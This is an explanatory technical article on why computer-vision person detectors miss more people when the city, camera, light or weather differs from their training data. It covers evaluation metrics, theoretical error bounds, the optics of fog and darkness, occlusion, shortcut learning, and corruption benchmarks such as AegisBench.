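# How person detectors lose accuracy when city conditions differ from their training data

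## What a person detector does and how its accuracy is measured

A person detector is a trained model that draws a box around each person in a camera image and gives each box a confidence score. Carmakers use such models for automatic braking, rescue teams run them over drone footage, and armed forces build them into surveillance and targeting systems. To train a detector, annotators mark the people in a large collection of images by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its boxes agree with theirs. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues report in *Pedestrian Detection* that labelling 2.3 hours of street video from Los Angeles took about 400 hours. Partly because labelling is so slow, many collections come from a few filming sessions. A detector trained on one of them usually misses more people, or raises more false alarms, when the city, the camera or the light changes.

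### From a street image to a list of boxes

A person's height in a camera image, measured in pixels, halves when their distance from the camera doubles. With the camera that Dollár and colleagues mounted behind a car's windscreen, a person 1.8 metres tall standing *d* metres away is about 1800/*d* pixels high, which makes 80 pixels at 22 metres and 30 pixels at 60 metres. A car at 55 km/h covers those distances in about 1.5 and 4 seconds. About 69% of the pedestrians in their Los Angeles footage were between 30 and 80 pixels high, and human annotators also had trouble with those below 30 pixels.

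A neural network then computes candidate boxes from the pixels. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) represents a detector's output for an image *x* as a set of triples (*b*, *c*, *s*), where *b* is a box, *c* a class label such as "person", and *s* a confidence score. The paper notes that the later steps cannot recover a person for whom the network proposed no box.

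A detector usually produces several candidate boxes for the same person. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the highest score and deletes any other that overlaps it by more than a set amount. In a dense crowd, this can delete correct detections, because the boxes of two real people can overlap that much.

Finally, the system reports every remaining box whose score meets a cutoff, called the operating threshold, and discards the rest. Ultralytics, a software company that maintains a popular series of detectors, sets the default threshold at 0.25 and lets users change it.

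Detectors differ mainly in how they arrive at the boxes, and Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, trace the main families:

- Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may hold an object, then classify each region and adjust its box.
- Single-stage detectors, among them most of the YOLO series, predict boxes and classes over the whole image in one pass, which saves time.
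- Transformer detectors, which descend from a 2020 model called DETR, output a set of objects directly and need no removal of duplicates. (YOLO26, a single-stage design, also manages without it.)
- Open-vocabulary detectors take a text query along with the image, so a user can ask for "person" or "bag" without retraining the model.

### Recall, precision and the threshold

Evaluators score a detector by comparing its boxes with the annotators' boxes. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Most pedestrian tests accept a match above 0.5, which requires two boxes of equal size to share more than two thirds of their area. Dollár and colleagues found that changing this threshold has little effect on the measured miss rate below about 0.6, but that the miss rate climbs steeply above it.

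Matching starts with the most confident box, and each annotated person can match only once. A matched box is a true positive. A box with no partner is a false positive, and so is a second box on the same person. A person without a box is a false negative. From these counts follow the two basic measures:

- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of the people present that the detector finds;
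- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of its reports that are correct.

The miss rate is one minus recall. True negatives are not counted, because an image has no definite number of places where a detector correctly drew no box. A claim that a detector is "95% accurate" therefore has no fixed meaning unless it names the measure used.

Suppose 100 people are present, and the detector finds 80 of them and draws 20 false boxes. Recall is 80/100, or 0.8, and precision is 80/(80 + 20), also 0.8. The table adds results for the same imaginary detector at two other thresholds.

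| Threshold | People found | People missed | False boxes | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 | 10 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

Lowering the threshold never reduces the number of people found, but it nearly always adds false boxes, and in bad conditions it can add a great many. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set a standard detector's threshold on clear daytime images so that it would miss at most 20% of objects, counting vehicles as well as people. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% at the same threshold. Lower thresholds brought the misses back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false boxes per image.

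The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Taylor and colleagues express this as λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has probability *p* of containing a real object, the expected penalty is λ*p* for discarding it and 1 − *p* for keeping it. Keeping it is better when *p* is at least 1/(1 + λ), so the threshold is 0.5 when λ = 1 and 0.1 when λ = 9.

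This rule works only if the detector's scores behave like probabilities, so that about 70% of the boxes with a score of 0.7 are correct. Such scores are called calibrated, and raw scores often are not. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tuned three detectors on two sets of drone images and chose each threshold to give the best balance of precision and recall on clear images. They kept these thresholds fixed for all later tests because a deployed system's threshold is set before its mission. The thresholds ranged from 0.30 to 0.99, so a score of 0.9 may be far above one model's threshold but below another's.

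No single threshold suits every training run of a detector design. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, trained four designs eleven times each and looked for the highest threshold that minimized misses of nearby pedestrians. That threshold varied greatly between training runs of the same design.

### Scores that cover many thresholds

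The most common single number for comparing detectors without choosing a threshold is average precision (AP). The evaluator lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. A perfect detector scores 1, or 100 as a percentage. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over object classes, and in many tests also over overlap limits from 0.50 to 0.95, so that loosely placed boxes lower the score. The YOLO26 models reach 40.9 to 57.5 mAP on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs. Because these scores cover many kinds of object and depend on how tightly the boxes fit, they do not measure the share of people the models miss.

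The query also affects the scores of open-vocabulary detectors. In *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran four of these detectors on forest images. GLIP had an AP for people of 48.6 when the query was "person" alone and 58.7 when it also named gloves. OWLv2, which encodes the query terms independently of the image, had an AP of 58.0 for both queries.

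Driving research prefers the log-average miss rate. A car can tolerate only so many false alarms per image, however many pedestrians are about, and Dollár and colleagues built the measure around that limit. The evaluator picks nine false-alarm rates between 0.01 and 1 per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and reads off the miss rate *m* at each. The score is their geometric mean:

LAMR = exp[(ln *m*₁ + ln *m*₂ + … + ln *m*₉) / 9]

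A lower result is better. The result is usually close to the miss rate at one false box per ten images. At that rate, a detector processing 30 images a second still produces three false boxes a second, before any filtering over time.

Both kinds of summary score can rank detectors differently from a test at the threshold in use. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026), the model with the best mAP drew 920 false boxes at a fixed low threshold. A rival drew 745, missed only 20 more apples, and had a better overall balance between false boxes and missed apples. Feifel and colleagues found that a pedestrian detector's log-average miss rate was unrelated to the number of false boxes it produced at the threshold chosen to protect people near the car.

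A score also depends on which people the evaluator counts. Most published pedestrian results refer to a "reasonable" subset, meaning people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. On one of TU Delft's leaderboards for EuroCity Persons, a dataset from 31 European cities, the leading entry has a log-average miss rate of 4.2% on the reasonable subset and 21.6% on partly hidden people. The scoring rules also exclude people who are behind glass, sitting or lying down, so a detector is not penalized for missing them. Feifel and colleagues object that the reasonable subset can leave out a pedestrian directly in front of the car if enough of their body is hidden, while it includes many small figures in the distance.

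### Three forms of distribution shift

Each of these scores describes a detector's performance on one set of images. The images *x* and their correct labels *y* come from a joint distribution P(*x*, *y*). Distribution shift means that this distribution differs between the source conditions, where the training data came from, and the target conditions, where the detector works. The joint distribution can change in three ways, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) separates much as follows.

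Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of images, P(*x*), while the correct label for any given image stays the same. For example, a detector trained on daytime streets may be used at night, when people look different but should still be labeled as people. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reproduces this case with dashboard-camera images and reports a sharp fall in performance.

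Prior shift is a change in how common each class is, P(*y*), while the members of each class look the same. For example, one city may have more pedestrians than another. Suppose the imaginary detector's 80 correct and 20 false boxes came from 100 images of a busy street, and that 100 images of a quiet street contain only 10 people. The detector still finds 8 of the 10 and draws 20 false boxes on bins and signposts. Its recall stays at 0.80, but its precision drops from 0.80 to 8/28, or 0.29. A change in the share of combatants among the people in view would have the same effect on a system meant to pick them out.

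Concept shift is a change in P(*y* | *x*), in which the same appearance comes to mean something else. An orange vest may mark a road worker in one city and a motorcycle-taxi driver in another. Concept shift also occurs when fighters stop wearing uniforms. It is rare when the task is only to find people, because a human figure is a person everywhere. In that task, it arises mostly from differences in labelling rules, such as when one dataset counts cyclists as pedestrians and another does not.

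Papers use the term "concept shift" differently. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) uses it for cases where the images and their relation to the labels change together, and treats unusual traffic scenes as a mixture of all three forms of shift. In practice, moving a detector from one city to another also tends to involve a mixture.

### What varies in a city

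How a person appears in an image depends first on the camera's resolution, lens, noise and colour rendering, and on whether it records visible light or heat. The camera's mounting height and angle determine which side of a person it records. Dollár and colleagues found that people seen from a car appear upright in a narrow horizontal band across the middle of the image. From a rooftop or a drone, they can appear anywhere in the image, foreshortened, with the head and shoulders in front. *ROD-Dataset* (2026) notes that a phone in a walker's hand also differs from vehicle and drone cameras in height, motion and the mix of objects it records.

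Light varies with the time of day, the season and the street lamps, and weather can bring rain, fog, snow, dust or glare. Street layout affects how far away people are, what is behind them and what blocks the camera's view of them. In the Los Angeles footage, 70% of pedestrians were at least partly hidden in at least one frame, usually the lower part of the body. Clothing changes a person's outline and contrast with the background, and it varies with climate, custom and occupation.

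Datasets differ in crowding more than in almost anything else. In *Pedestrian Detection*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022) count 0.32 people per image in the Los Angeles data, 6.47 in CityPersons (street scenes from cities in and near Germany), 9.2 in EuroCity Persons and 22.64 in CrowdHuman, a collection of images from the web. A detector that uses only the Los Angeles data is trained on very few examples of people standing in front of one another.

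### Three questions about a person in an image

Recall, precision and their summaries measure only how well a detector finds and locates people. Some datasets test this more narrowly than others. Dollár and colleagues distinguish "pedestrian" datasets, which contain upright people who may be walking, from "person" datasets, which contain people in any pose. A good result on a pedestrian dataset is weak evidence that a detector will find someone who is crouching or crawling.

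Detecting what a person is doing or carrying requires separate labels and tests. In the forest images of Kim and colleagues, four detectors without special training had an AP of 54 to 58 for people. For clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags lying on the ground apart from people, their average AP was between 4 and 18. Training on forest images raised these averages to between 37 and 55. The annotators did not separately label bags on people's shoulders, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about objects in a person's hands. It does show that a detector can score well on people and poorly on small objects in the same scenes.

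Detecting a person does not establish their legal status. The law of armed conflict allows attacks on combatants but not on civilians, a rule known as distinction. Whether someone is a combatant or a civilian depends on membership, conduct and circumstances that may not appear in the image at all. For example, a soldier and a shopkeeper guarding his premises could stand in the same street with the same type of rifle. A detector could box both men correctly, and a second model could label both rifles correctly, but neither output would show which man is the combatant.

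## Why a change of conditions costs accuracy

A detector learns patterns in its training images that help it find people. Some of these patterns, such as a head above a pair of shoulders, hold in every city, while others, such as a pavement under the person's feet, hold only where the images came from. New conditions can break the local patterns, and fog, darkness or distance can also remove detail that any detector would need. Learning theory puts an upper limit on the resulting error, and optics shows how much detail is lost.

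### A limit on the error in new conditions

The standard theoretical result covers a simpler task than detection. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a model *h* that gives each image one of two labels, for example "person" or "no person". They prove that its error in the target conditions obeys

εₜ(*h*) ≤ εₛ(*h*) + ½ *d*(S, T) + λ

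The terms have these meanings:

- εₛ(*h*) is the source error, the share of source images that *h* labels wrongly, and εₜ(*h*) is the same share for target images.
- *d*(S, T) is the divergence between the two sets of conditions. Take every pair of models of the same design, and compare how often the two disagree on source images with how often they disagree on target images. The divergence is twice the largest gap, so it lies between 0 and 2.
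- λ is the joint error, the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model of that design could reach.

To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the model whose errors on source and target images add up to λ. On target images, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree on target images at most ½ *d*(S, T) more often than on source images. On source images, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most εₛ(*h*) + εₛ(*h*\*) of the time. Adding these terms gives the bound. The full theorem adds a term for the uncertainty of estimating the divergence from a limited number of images.

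Suppose a model has a source error of 5%, half the divergence is 20%, and the joint error λ is 4%. The target error is then at most 29%. This bound is useful as a warning that a low source error guarantees little when the divergence or the joint error is large, but it is a poor forecast because the target error could be anywhere from 0 to 29%.

The bound can be far higher than the model's actual error. This is because the divergence depends on the worst pair of models, which need not include the model in use, and also counts differences irrelevant to the task. For example, if the new camera prints the time in a corner of every image, a neural network can tell the two sets of images apart perfectly. Half the divergence then reaches its maximum of 1, and the bound rises above 100%, so it no longer limits the error. But if the model in use doesn't rely on that corner, the printed time may not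 reduce its accuracy at all.

The joint error and the divergence are also hard to estimate. Estimating the joint error, λ, requires labelled target images, and anyone who has those can measure the target error directly. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) describes the bound as very conservative and often loose because of this term. Ben-David and colleagues approximate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. The fewer mistakes the classifier makes, the larger the divergence. But for neural networks, nobody can search the whole family of models for the largest gap. Breitholtz and Johansson point out in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (2023) that an incomplete search underestimates the divergence. The resulting bound is then no longer guaranteed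 to hold.

Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 bounds of this type and calculated four, including two they had adapted themselves, for networks that classify handwritten digits and chest X-rays. They built the source and target sets to overlap, which favours the bounds. All four still allowed errors above 100% until the researchers used part of the training data to tighten them. Some of the tightened bounds gave a meaningful limit, but it applied to the average of many randomly varied classifiers, and a buyer wants a limit for one model.

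The bound does not carry over to detectors. One reason, given by Deshmukh and colleagues, is that average precision depends on how a detector's boxes rank against one another, so it does not split into a separate error for each image. Another reason is that a detector's later stages work on candidate boxes that the detector itself proposed, whereas the bound assumes inputs that do not depend on the model. An overall error rate would also be a poor measure here, because if one candidate box in a thousand contains a person, a model that never reports anyone is wrong about only 0.1% of the boxes.

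### Missing information and unused information

The joint error λ is still useful for sorting out the causes of a miss. A detector may overlook someone because the image no longer holds enough detail to tell a person from a post. In that case even the best model makes errors on the target images, and λ is high. Or the detail may be there and the model may fail to use it. Then λ can be low: a model that works in both places exists, but training on source images alone did not produce it. (Conflicting labelling rules also raise λ.)

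More varied training images can teach a model to use detail that it has been ignoring, but they cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded. Capturing that detail requires a closer view, a longer lens, more light or a different kind of sensor.

Asking people to do the detector's job can help tell the cases apart. Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, created a human baseline on the Los Angeles street images and measured how far the best detectors fell short of it. If people can find someone in a single frame and the detector cannot, the information was present. If people also fail, the information may still be present, since a network may respond to differences too faint for the eye. Retraining the detector on labelled target images is a similar test. If it then does well, those images held enough information, but if it still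 does badly, it may only have had too few examples.

### Fog and contrast

Fog droplets scatter light out of the path between a person and the camera, and scatter daylight from elsewhere into it. The stray daylight, or airlight, lays a pale veil over everything distant. In 1924, the meteorologist Harald Koschmieder derived how fast contrast falls as a result. WMO's *Measurement of Visibility*, a guide by the World Meteorological Organization, states the law for an object seen against the sky at the horizon:

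*C*(*d*) = *C*₀ exp(−β*d*)

Here *C*₀ is the object's contrast close up, *d* is its distance, and β measures how much light the fog removes per metre. Visibility is the distance at which the contrast of a black object falls to the lowest level an observer can make out. Koschmieder put that level at 2%, so β is 3.91 divided by the visibility. In fog with a visibility of 200 metres, β is about 0.0196 per metre, and an object 100 metres away keeps exp(−1.96), or about 14%, of its contrast.

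That figure depends on the 2% threshold. The WMO now uses 5%, partly because pilots have to pick out runway markings against the ground, where contrast is lower than against the sky. With 5%, the same reported visibility of 200 metres means thinner fog, with β at about 0.015 and about 22% of the contrast remaining at 100 metres. If a test report gives only the visibility, without the threshold, the fog's density is therefore uncertain by about a third.

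Most people in a street stand in front of walls and vehicles, so fog's effect on pixels is more informative than its effect on contrast against the sky. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) uses the same law to add fog to clear street photographs. Each foggy pixel is a blend of the clear pixel, with weight *t* = exp(−β*d*), and the airlight, with weight 1 − *t*. For example, a dark coat might have a brightness of 40 and the wall behind it 120, on a linear scale from 0 to 255. With an airlight of 200 and *t* = 0.14, the coat becomes 178 and the wall 189, so the difference between them shrinks from 80 to 11.

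A difference of 11 levels is still in the image if the camera is not too noisy, so a detector that misses the coat is failing to use available information. But fog also reduces the difference between a fold in the coat and its surroundings from 5 levels to 0.7, which is less than one step on the scale, and rounding can erase it. Fog thus tends to remove fine texture before broad outlines, which should do more harm to a model that depends on texture than to one that depends on shape.

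How many people a detector finds depends on more than contrast. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) added fog and rain of varying strength to KITTI, a set of driving images from Germany. The effect on detection was linear for fog but more erratic for rain. WMO likewise advises more care when relating visibility to transmitted light in rain, snow or blowing sand than in fog. Even at nearly equal contrast, one of the drone detectors tested by Vinaykumar and Kamasani had a recall of 0.39 in simulated smoke but 0.06 in simulated dust.

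### Darkness and photon noise

A camera sensor counts photons, the particles of light, which arrive at random times. If a pixel collects *N* photons on average, the count varies from frame to frame with a standard deviation of √*N*. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore *N*/√*N* = √*N*. *Noise, signal-to-noise ratio and dynamic range*, a textbook chapter from MIT, states that a better sensor cannot remove this noise, because it comes from the light itself.

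Photographers measure light in stops, and each stop down halves the light. A drop of four stops leaves a sixteenth of the photons and a quarter of the signal-to-noise ratio. For example, a pixel that collected 1,600 photons with a ratio of 40 would collect 100 with a ratio of 10.

In deep shadow the loss is steeper, because the electronics add a fixed amount of noise. If that noise is σ electrons and each counted photon gives one electron, the ratio becomes *N*/√(*N* + σ²). *Structured Kernel Estimation for Photon-Limited Deconvolution* (2023) takes σ = 1.6 as a typical value. With that value, a pixel with 16 photons has a ratio of 3.7, and four stops less light leaves 1 photon and a ratio of 0.5, about a seventh of what it was. According to the paper, a single frame becomes too noisy for any meaningful recovery at about 2.6 photons per pixel.

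A detector, however, combines information from many pixels. Averaging over the 400 pixels of a nearby figure improves the signal-to-noise ratio twentyfold, so a large dim shape can stay detectable even when every pixel in it is mostly noise. But averaging blurs away small features, and a distant figure has few pixels to average, so darkness reduces accuracy most for people who already appear small in the image.

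Cameras can compensate for darkness by raising the gain, which amplifies noise along with the signal, or by lengthening the exposure, which blurs anything that moves. A person crossing the view at 1.5 metres per second, 10 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moves about 0.3 pixels in the image during an exposure of 1/480 of a second. Lengthening the exposure to 1/30 of a second, to make up for four stops less light, increases that movement to 5 pixels. The picture may then look bright enough, but the people in it are more blurred than those in the sharp daytime images used to train the detector.

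Strong sunlight can hide people too. According to the MIT chapter, a phone sensor can record a brightness range of 10 to 12 stops, while some outdoor scenes with sun and shadow span more than 20. If the exposure is set for a sunlit wall, a person in a dark doorway may come out uniformly black, with no detail that software could recover.

### Distance and occlusion

A person of height *H* at distance *d* is *fH*/*d* pixels tall in the image, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With *f* = 1,000, someone 1.7 metres tall measures 34 pixels at 50 metres and 17 at 100 metres. Each doubling of distance halves the person's height in pixels but quarters the number of pixels on the body. The table compares this loss with the loss of contrast in fog with a visibility of 200 metres, for both thresholds.

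| Distance | Height of a 1.7 m person | Contrast left (2% threshold) | Contrast left (5% threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 68 pixels | 61% | 69% |
| 50 m | 34 pixels | 38% | 47% |
| 100 m | 17 pixels | 14% | 22% |
| 200 m | 8.5 pixels | 2% | 5% |

A person's height in pixels also depends on the lens. If the focal length is half that of the training camera, a person 50 metres away appears the same size as a person 100 metres away did in the training images. A detector can therefore lose accuracy when its owner fits a wider lens, even if the city, light and weather stay the same.

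In older results on the Los Angeles images, detectors missed people who appeared small far more often than those who appeared large. *Too Far to See?* (2017) cites a detector with a log-average miss rate of 3.3% for people at least 80 pixels tall and 60.5% for all smaller ones. According to *The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China* (2020), the lowest miss rates by October 2019 were nearly 0% for the tallest group, 23% between 30 and 80 pixels, and 60% below 30 pixels.

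A detector's overall score can fall in a new city because more of the people there are far from the camera, even if it performs as well as before at each distance. Suppose it misses 3% of near people and 25% of distant ones. It misses 14% overall on a street where half the people are distant, and about 23% on a wide boulevard where nine in ten are. An engineer who saw only the overall figures might wrongly blame the weather or people's clothing.

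Occlusion hides body parts that a detector's score depends on. A simple model might add 2 points each for a head, a torso and legs, subtract 3 from the total, and convert the result into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function. Someone in full view would score 0.95, someone whose legs are behind a parked car 0.73, and someone with only the head showing 0.27. At a threshold of 0.5, the model would miss the last person, although the image still holds enough information for a human observer to recognise the head at once.

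Real networks combine parts in more complicated ways, but occlusion lowers their accuracy too. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) tested seven pedestrian detectors on people between 0 and 99% hidden, and performance fell as more of the body was hidden. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector missed 27% of the largely hidden pedestrians in KITTI and 3% of the fully visible ones. Occluded pedestrians in those images were also farther away on average, at 16.9 metres against 13.2, so occlusion may not explain the whole gap.

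Cities differ in how much people are hidden and in what hides them. A detector trained where parked cars hide people's legs may come to depend on heads and shoulders. It would then do worse under market awnings, which hide heads, than its score for "partly hidden" people in the training city suggests.

### Shortcut learning

Detectors can lose accuracy even when every person is near, well lit and in full view. One possible cause is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't reliably do so elsewhere. Common examples are the background and a person's usual position in the image.

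Suppose 95% of the people in the training images stand on pavement, and 95% of the objects that could pass for people, such as slim tree trunks, stand on grass. A rule that checks only the ground is wrong 5% of the time. Training favours this rule because it lowers the source error, and testing on more images from the same streets will not reveal the problem. In a city where most people walk in the road, the same rule misses most of them. A model that used body shape, which was also visible in the training images, would have worked in both cities, so λ, the combined error of the best single model for both, is low.

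Position can serve as a shortcut because, on flat ground, it is tied to a person's size in the image. If a camera is 1.5 metres up and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 50 metres away appears 34 pixels tall, with their feet 30 pixels below the horizon. The ratio between the two numbers is the same at every distance, so a network can learn that people who appear small have their feet close to the horizon and people who appear large have them far below it. This relation fails for a person on a balcony 6 metres above the street, whose feet appear 90 pixels above the horizon at the same distance. It also fails for a drone camera pointing straight down, because the image has no horizon.

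*Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), a study of detectors on farm images, describes how a network could unintentionally learn to use position in the image. One design looked at a large area around each candidate, which included blank padding when the candidate was near the edge of the image. Because people who looked small tended to be near the top, the padding could indicate that a small person was likely. The study did not establish how much the network used this cue. It found that every detector performed worse on people in unusual poses, and some detectors performed much worse.

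Surroundings are sometimes a useful clue. A 17-pixel smudge may be impossible to identify by itself, but its position on a crossing is evidence that it is a person. A model that ignored context would probably be less accurate in conditions like those it was trained on, especially on small or dim figures. Reliance on surroundings is therefore likely to matter most when the body provides the least information, so fog or darkness in an unfamiliar city can reduce accuracy more than poor visibility or a new city would alone.

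A detector may still rely on a shortcut after training on images from the new city. In self-training, a common low-cost method, the detector labels the new images and learns from its own labels. *Domain Adaptive Object Detection via Dual-Stream Bilevel-Cycle Optimization* (2026) analyses a hard case in which those labels depend mostly on the background. It proves that standard self-training then converges to a false solution, with an error in box placement that more self-training cannot remove.

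### What only measurement can settle

The optical laws determine the signal that reaches a detector, but not the score the detector assigns. If fog lowers every score by 0.3, a person who scored 0.9 on a clear day still passes a threshold of 0.5, but one who scored 0.7 does not. The number of people missed depends on how many scored close to the threshold, which varies between detectors with the same average precision. The effect of combined conditions is even harder to predict. Fog that leaves 14% of the brightness difference, together with four stops less light, leaves about 3.5% of the original difference relative to the noise if the scene is otherwise equally bright, but no formula converts that percentage into recall.

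Theory also cannot identify the shortcuts in a particular network, because they depend on its training images and on chance differences between training runs. *ODD* (2025), a paper on estimating performance under distribution shift, concludes that divergence is usually too hard to estimate for target performance to be calculated from the theoretical bounds.

Some methods estimate accuracy in a new place from unlabelled images taken there. In *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction*, O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues (2022) trained pedestrian classifiers on American street images and predicted their results on two other datasets, one of them German. They took the numbers that a network computes just before its answer and divided the range of these numbers into regions. They used labelled test images from the home dataset to measure the rate of right and wrong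 answers in each region. To forecast accuracy on the new images, they weighted these rates by the share of new images in each region, and counted images outside all tested regions as "unknown". The method assumes that each region's error rate stays the same in the new city. If a shortcut makes a tree trunk in the new city resemble a person from the old one, the forecast will be too high.

A labelled sample from the target conditions avoids that assumption and takes only a moderate amount of labelling. If a detector's recall is near 0.8, testing it on 400 people seen in separate scenes measures recall to within about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. Video frames of the same few people would give a much less certain estimate because the results are not independent. The measurement applies only to the mix of light, weather, distances and crowding in the sample, so a test on 400 people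 filmed at noon in July does not establish recall on a wet night in December.

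## Experiments that alter images under control

When a detector misses more people in a new city, the light, the camera, the crowding and the clothing have usually changed together, so researchers cannot tell from the misses alone which change caused them. They can separate the causes by using software to add one effect, such as fog or blur, to labelled test images and running the same detector on the originals and the altered copies. The people and their correct boxes are the same in both sets, so the added effect must account for any difference in score. Researchers call such an effect a synthetic corruption, and they usually apply it at several strengths to see how quickly accuracy falls.

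### Fifteen effects on street scenes

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, brought this design to driving scenes. They took 15 effects from an earlier test of image classifiers, covering noise, blur, weather and digital damage such as heavy JPEG compression, and applied each at five strengths. If *P*(*c*, *s*) is the average precision under effect *c* at strength *s*, the share of its accuracy that a detector keeps is

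retained share = (mean of *P*(*c*, *s*) over all 75 combinations) / *P*(clean)

When the images were altered, a standard Faster R-CNN detector kept 60% of its accuracy on PASCAL VOC, a collection of fairly simple photographs, and 50% on COCO. It kept only 33% on Cityscapes, the street scenes used to make CityPersons, where AP fell from 36.4 to 12.2. Street scenes contain many small objects, which may explain the larger loss. The scores cover vehicles as well as people.

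How much an effect changed the pixels was a poor predictor of how much it reduced accuracy. Impulse noise reduced accuracy drastically, even though it alters only scattered pixels. The detector performed fairly well under fog and added brightness, which change almost every pixel but leave local shapes intact.

Michaelis and colleagues also tested whether reliance on texture was part of the problem. They redrew the training images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which replaces the texture but keeps the outlines, and trained a second detector on both the originals and the redrawn copies. It matched the first detector on clean Cityscapes images, with an AP of 36.3, and averaged 17.2 on the altered images, compared with 12.2 for the first. In carefully rendered fog with a β of 0.02 per metre (a visibility of about 200 metres at the 2% threshold), the first detector kept 51% of its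 clean AP and the second kept 72%. Both processed the same foggy images, so a good part of the first detector's loss came from information in the images that it failed to use. The result also fits the expectation that fog harms models that depend on texture more than those that depend on shape.

### Nine effects on drone images

AegisBench, by Vinaykumar and Kamasani, is the most detailed experiment on person detection alone. It covers two datasets made for search and rescue. HERIDAL's test set has 101 high-altitude images of wilderness, with 337 people in them. SARD's has 862 frames of drone video from lower altitude, with 1,097 people in them. Actors play the injured and the lost in SARD. Hardly any of the images are urban, so the results are better evidence of how detectors respond to each effect than of their recall on city streets.

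Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained a two-stage detector (Faster R-CNN), a single-stage detector (YOLOv11) and a transformer (RT-DETR) on each of two datasets. They then applied nine effects to the images, modelled on floods, wildfires, storms and dust from collapsed buildings, at three strengths each. Counting the clean images, this gives 28 conditions for each detector on each dataset, or 168 in all. For every effect except rain, they checked that a measurable property of the images, such as contrast or mean brightness, changed steadily from one strength to the next. They did not fit the strengths to measurements from real disasters.

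The table gives the range of recall across the three detectors with each effect at its strongest. The thresholds were chosen on clean images.

| Condition | Recall on HERIDAL | Recall on SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.745–0.792 | 0.879–0.891 |
| Sun glare on water | 0.614–0.682 | 0.629–0.666 |
| Standing water | 0.326–0.472 | 0.459–0.495 |
| Muddy-water tint | 0.024–0.163 | 0.074–0.191 |
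| Smoke | 0.148–0.407 | 0.303–0.391 |
| Firelight | 0.086–0.401 | 0.099–0.407 |
| Dust | 0.071–0.104 | 0.050–0.160 |
| Rain | 0.003–0.056 | 0.778–0.855 |
| Motion blur | 0.000–0.003 | 0.329–0.478 |
| Low light (4.5 stops) | 0.000 | 0.000 |

An average over these rows would not help a buyer much, because a detector can be nearly unaffected by one condition and useless in another. Recall alone can also mislead. Glare reduced recall less than most other effects did, but on SARD strong glare raised Faster R-CNN's false boxes from 33 to 655 and lowered its precision from 0.967 to 0.513, so nearly half of its detections were wrong.

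Rain reduced recall only slightly on SARD but almost to zero on HERIDAL, probably because the software scales the length of the rain streaks with the size of the image. At the strongest setting, the streaks are about 120 pixels long on a HERIDAL image and 19 on a SARD frame. Most people in both datasets have boxes between 32 and 96 pixels across, so a HERIDAL streak can be longer than a person, while a SARD streak covers only part of one. The software scales motion blur the same way. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not repeat the test with streaks and blur scaled to the size of the people, so these two rows cannot show whether altitude matters.

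Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, avoid this problem by scaling the blur length to the typical distance between neighbouring heads in each image. They tested 26 crowd-counting models on images altered with 23 effects at three strengths. Blurring the distant part of the scene, as a badly focused lens would, nearly doubled the average counting error. Haze raised it by 84%, overexposed highlights by 86%, and cast shadows by only 12%. The strengths of different effects are not equivalent, so the exact order means little, but a camera fault can evidently increase the error as much as bad weather.

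### Zero recall in low light

AegisBench's low-light effect dims each image, shifts its colours slightly towards blue and adds noise. Its three strengths remove 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 stops of light, and the strongest leaves about 1/22 of the original light. On SARD, recall at 1.6 stops was 0.42 for Faster R-CNN, 0.26 for RT-DETR and 0.18 for YOLOv11. At 2.9 stops, no detector's recall exceeded 0.08. At 4.5 stops, none of the three detected anyone in either dataset.

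In the dark, lowering the fixed score threshold for reporting a box would not have helped the detectors find people. Average precision (AP) covers all thresholds, and at 4.5 stops no detector's AP was above 0.010 on either dataset. But under the muddy-water tint, YOLOv11's recall on SARD was 0.19 at the fixed threshold, while its AP was 0.41. AP cannot exceed the highest recall that any threshold allows, so a lower threshold would have found at least about 41% of the people, but with more false boxes.

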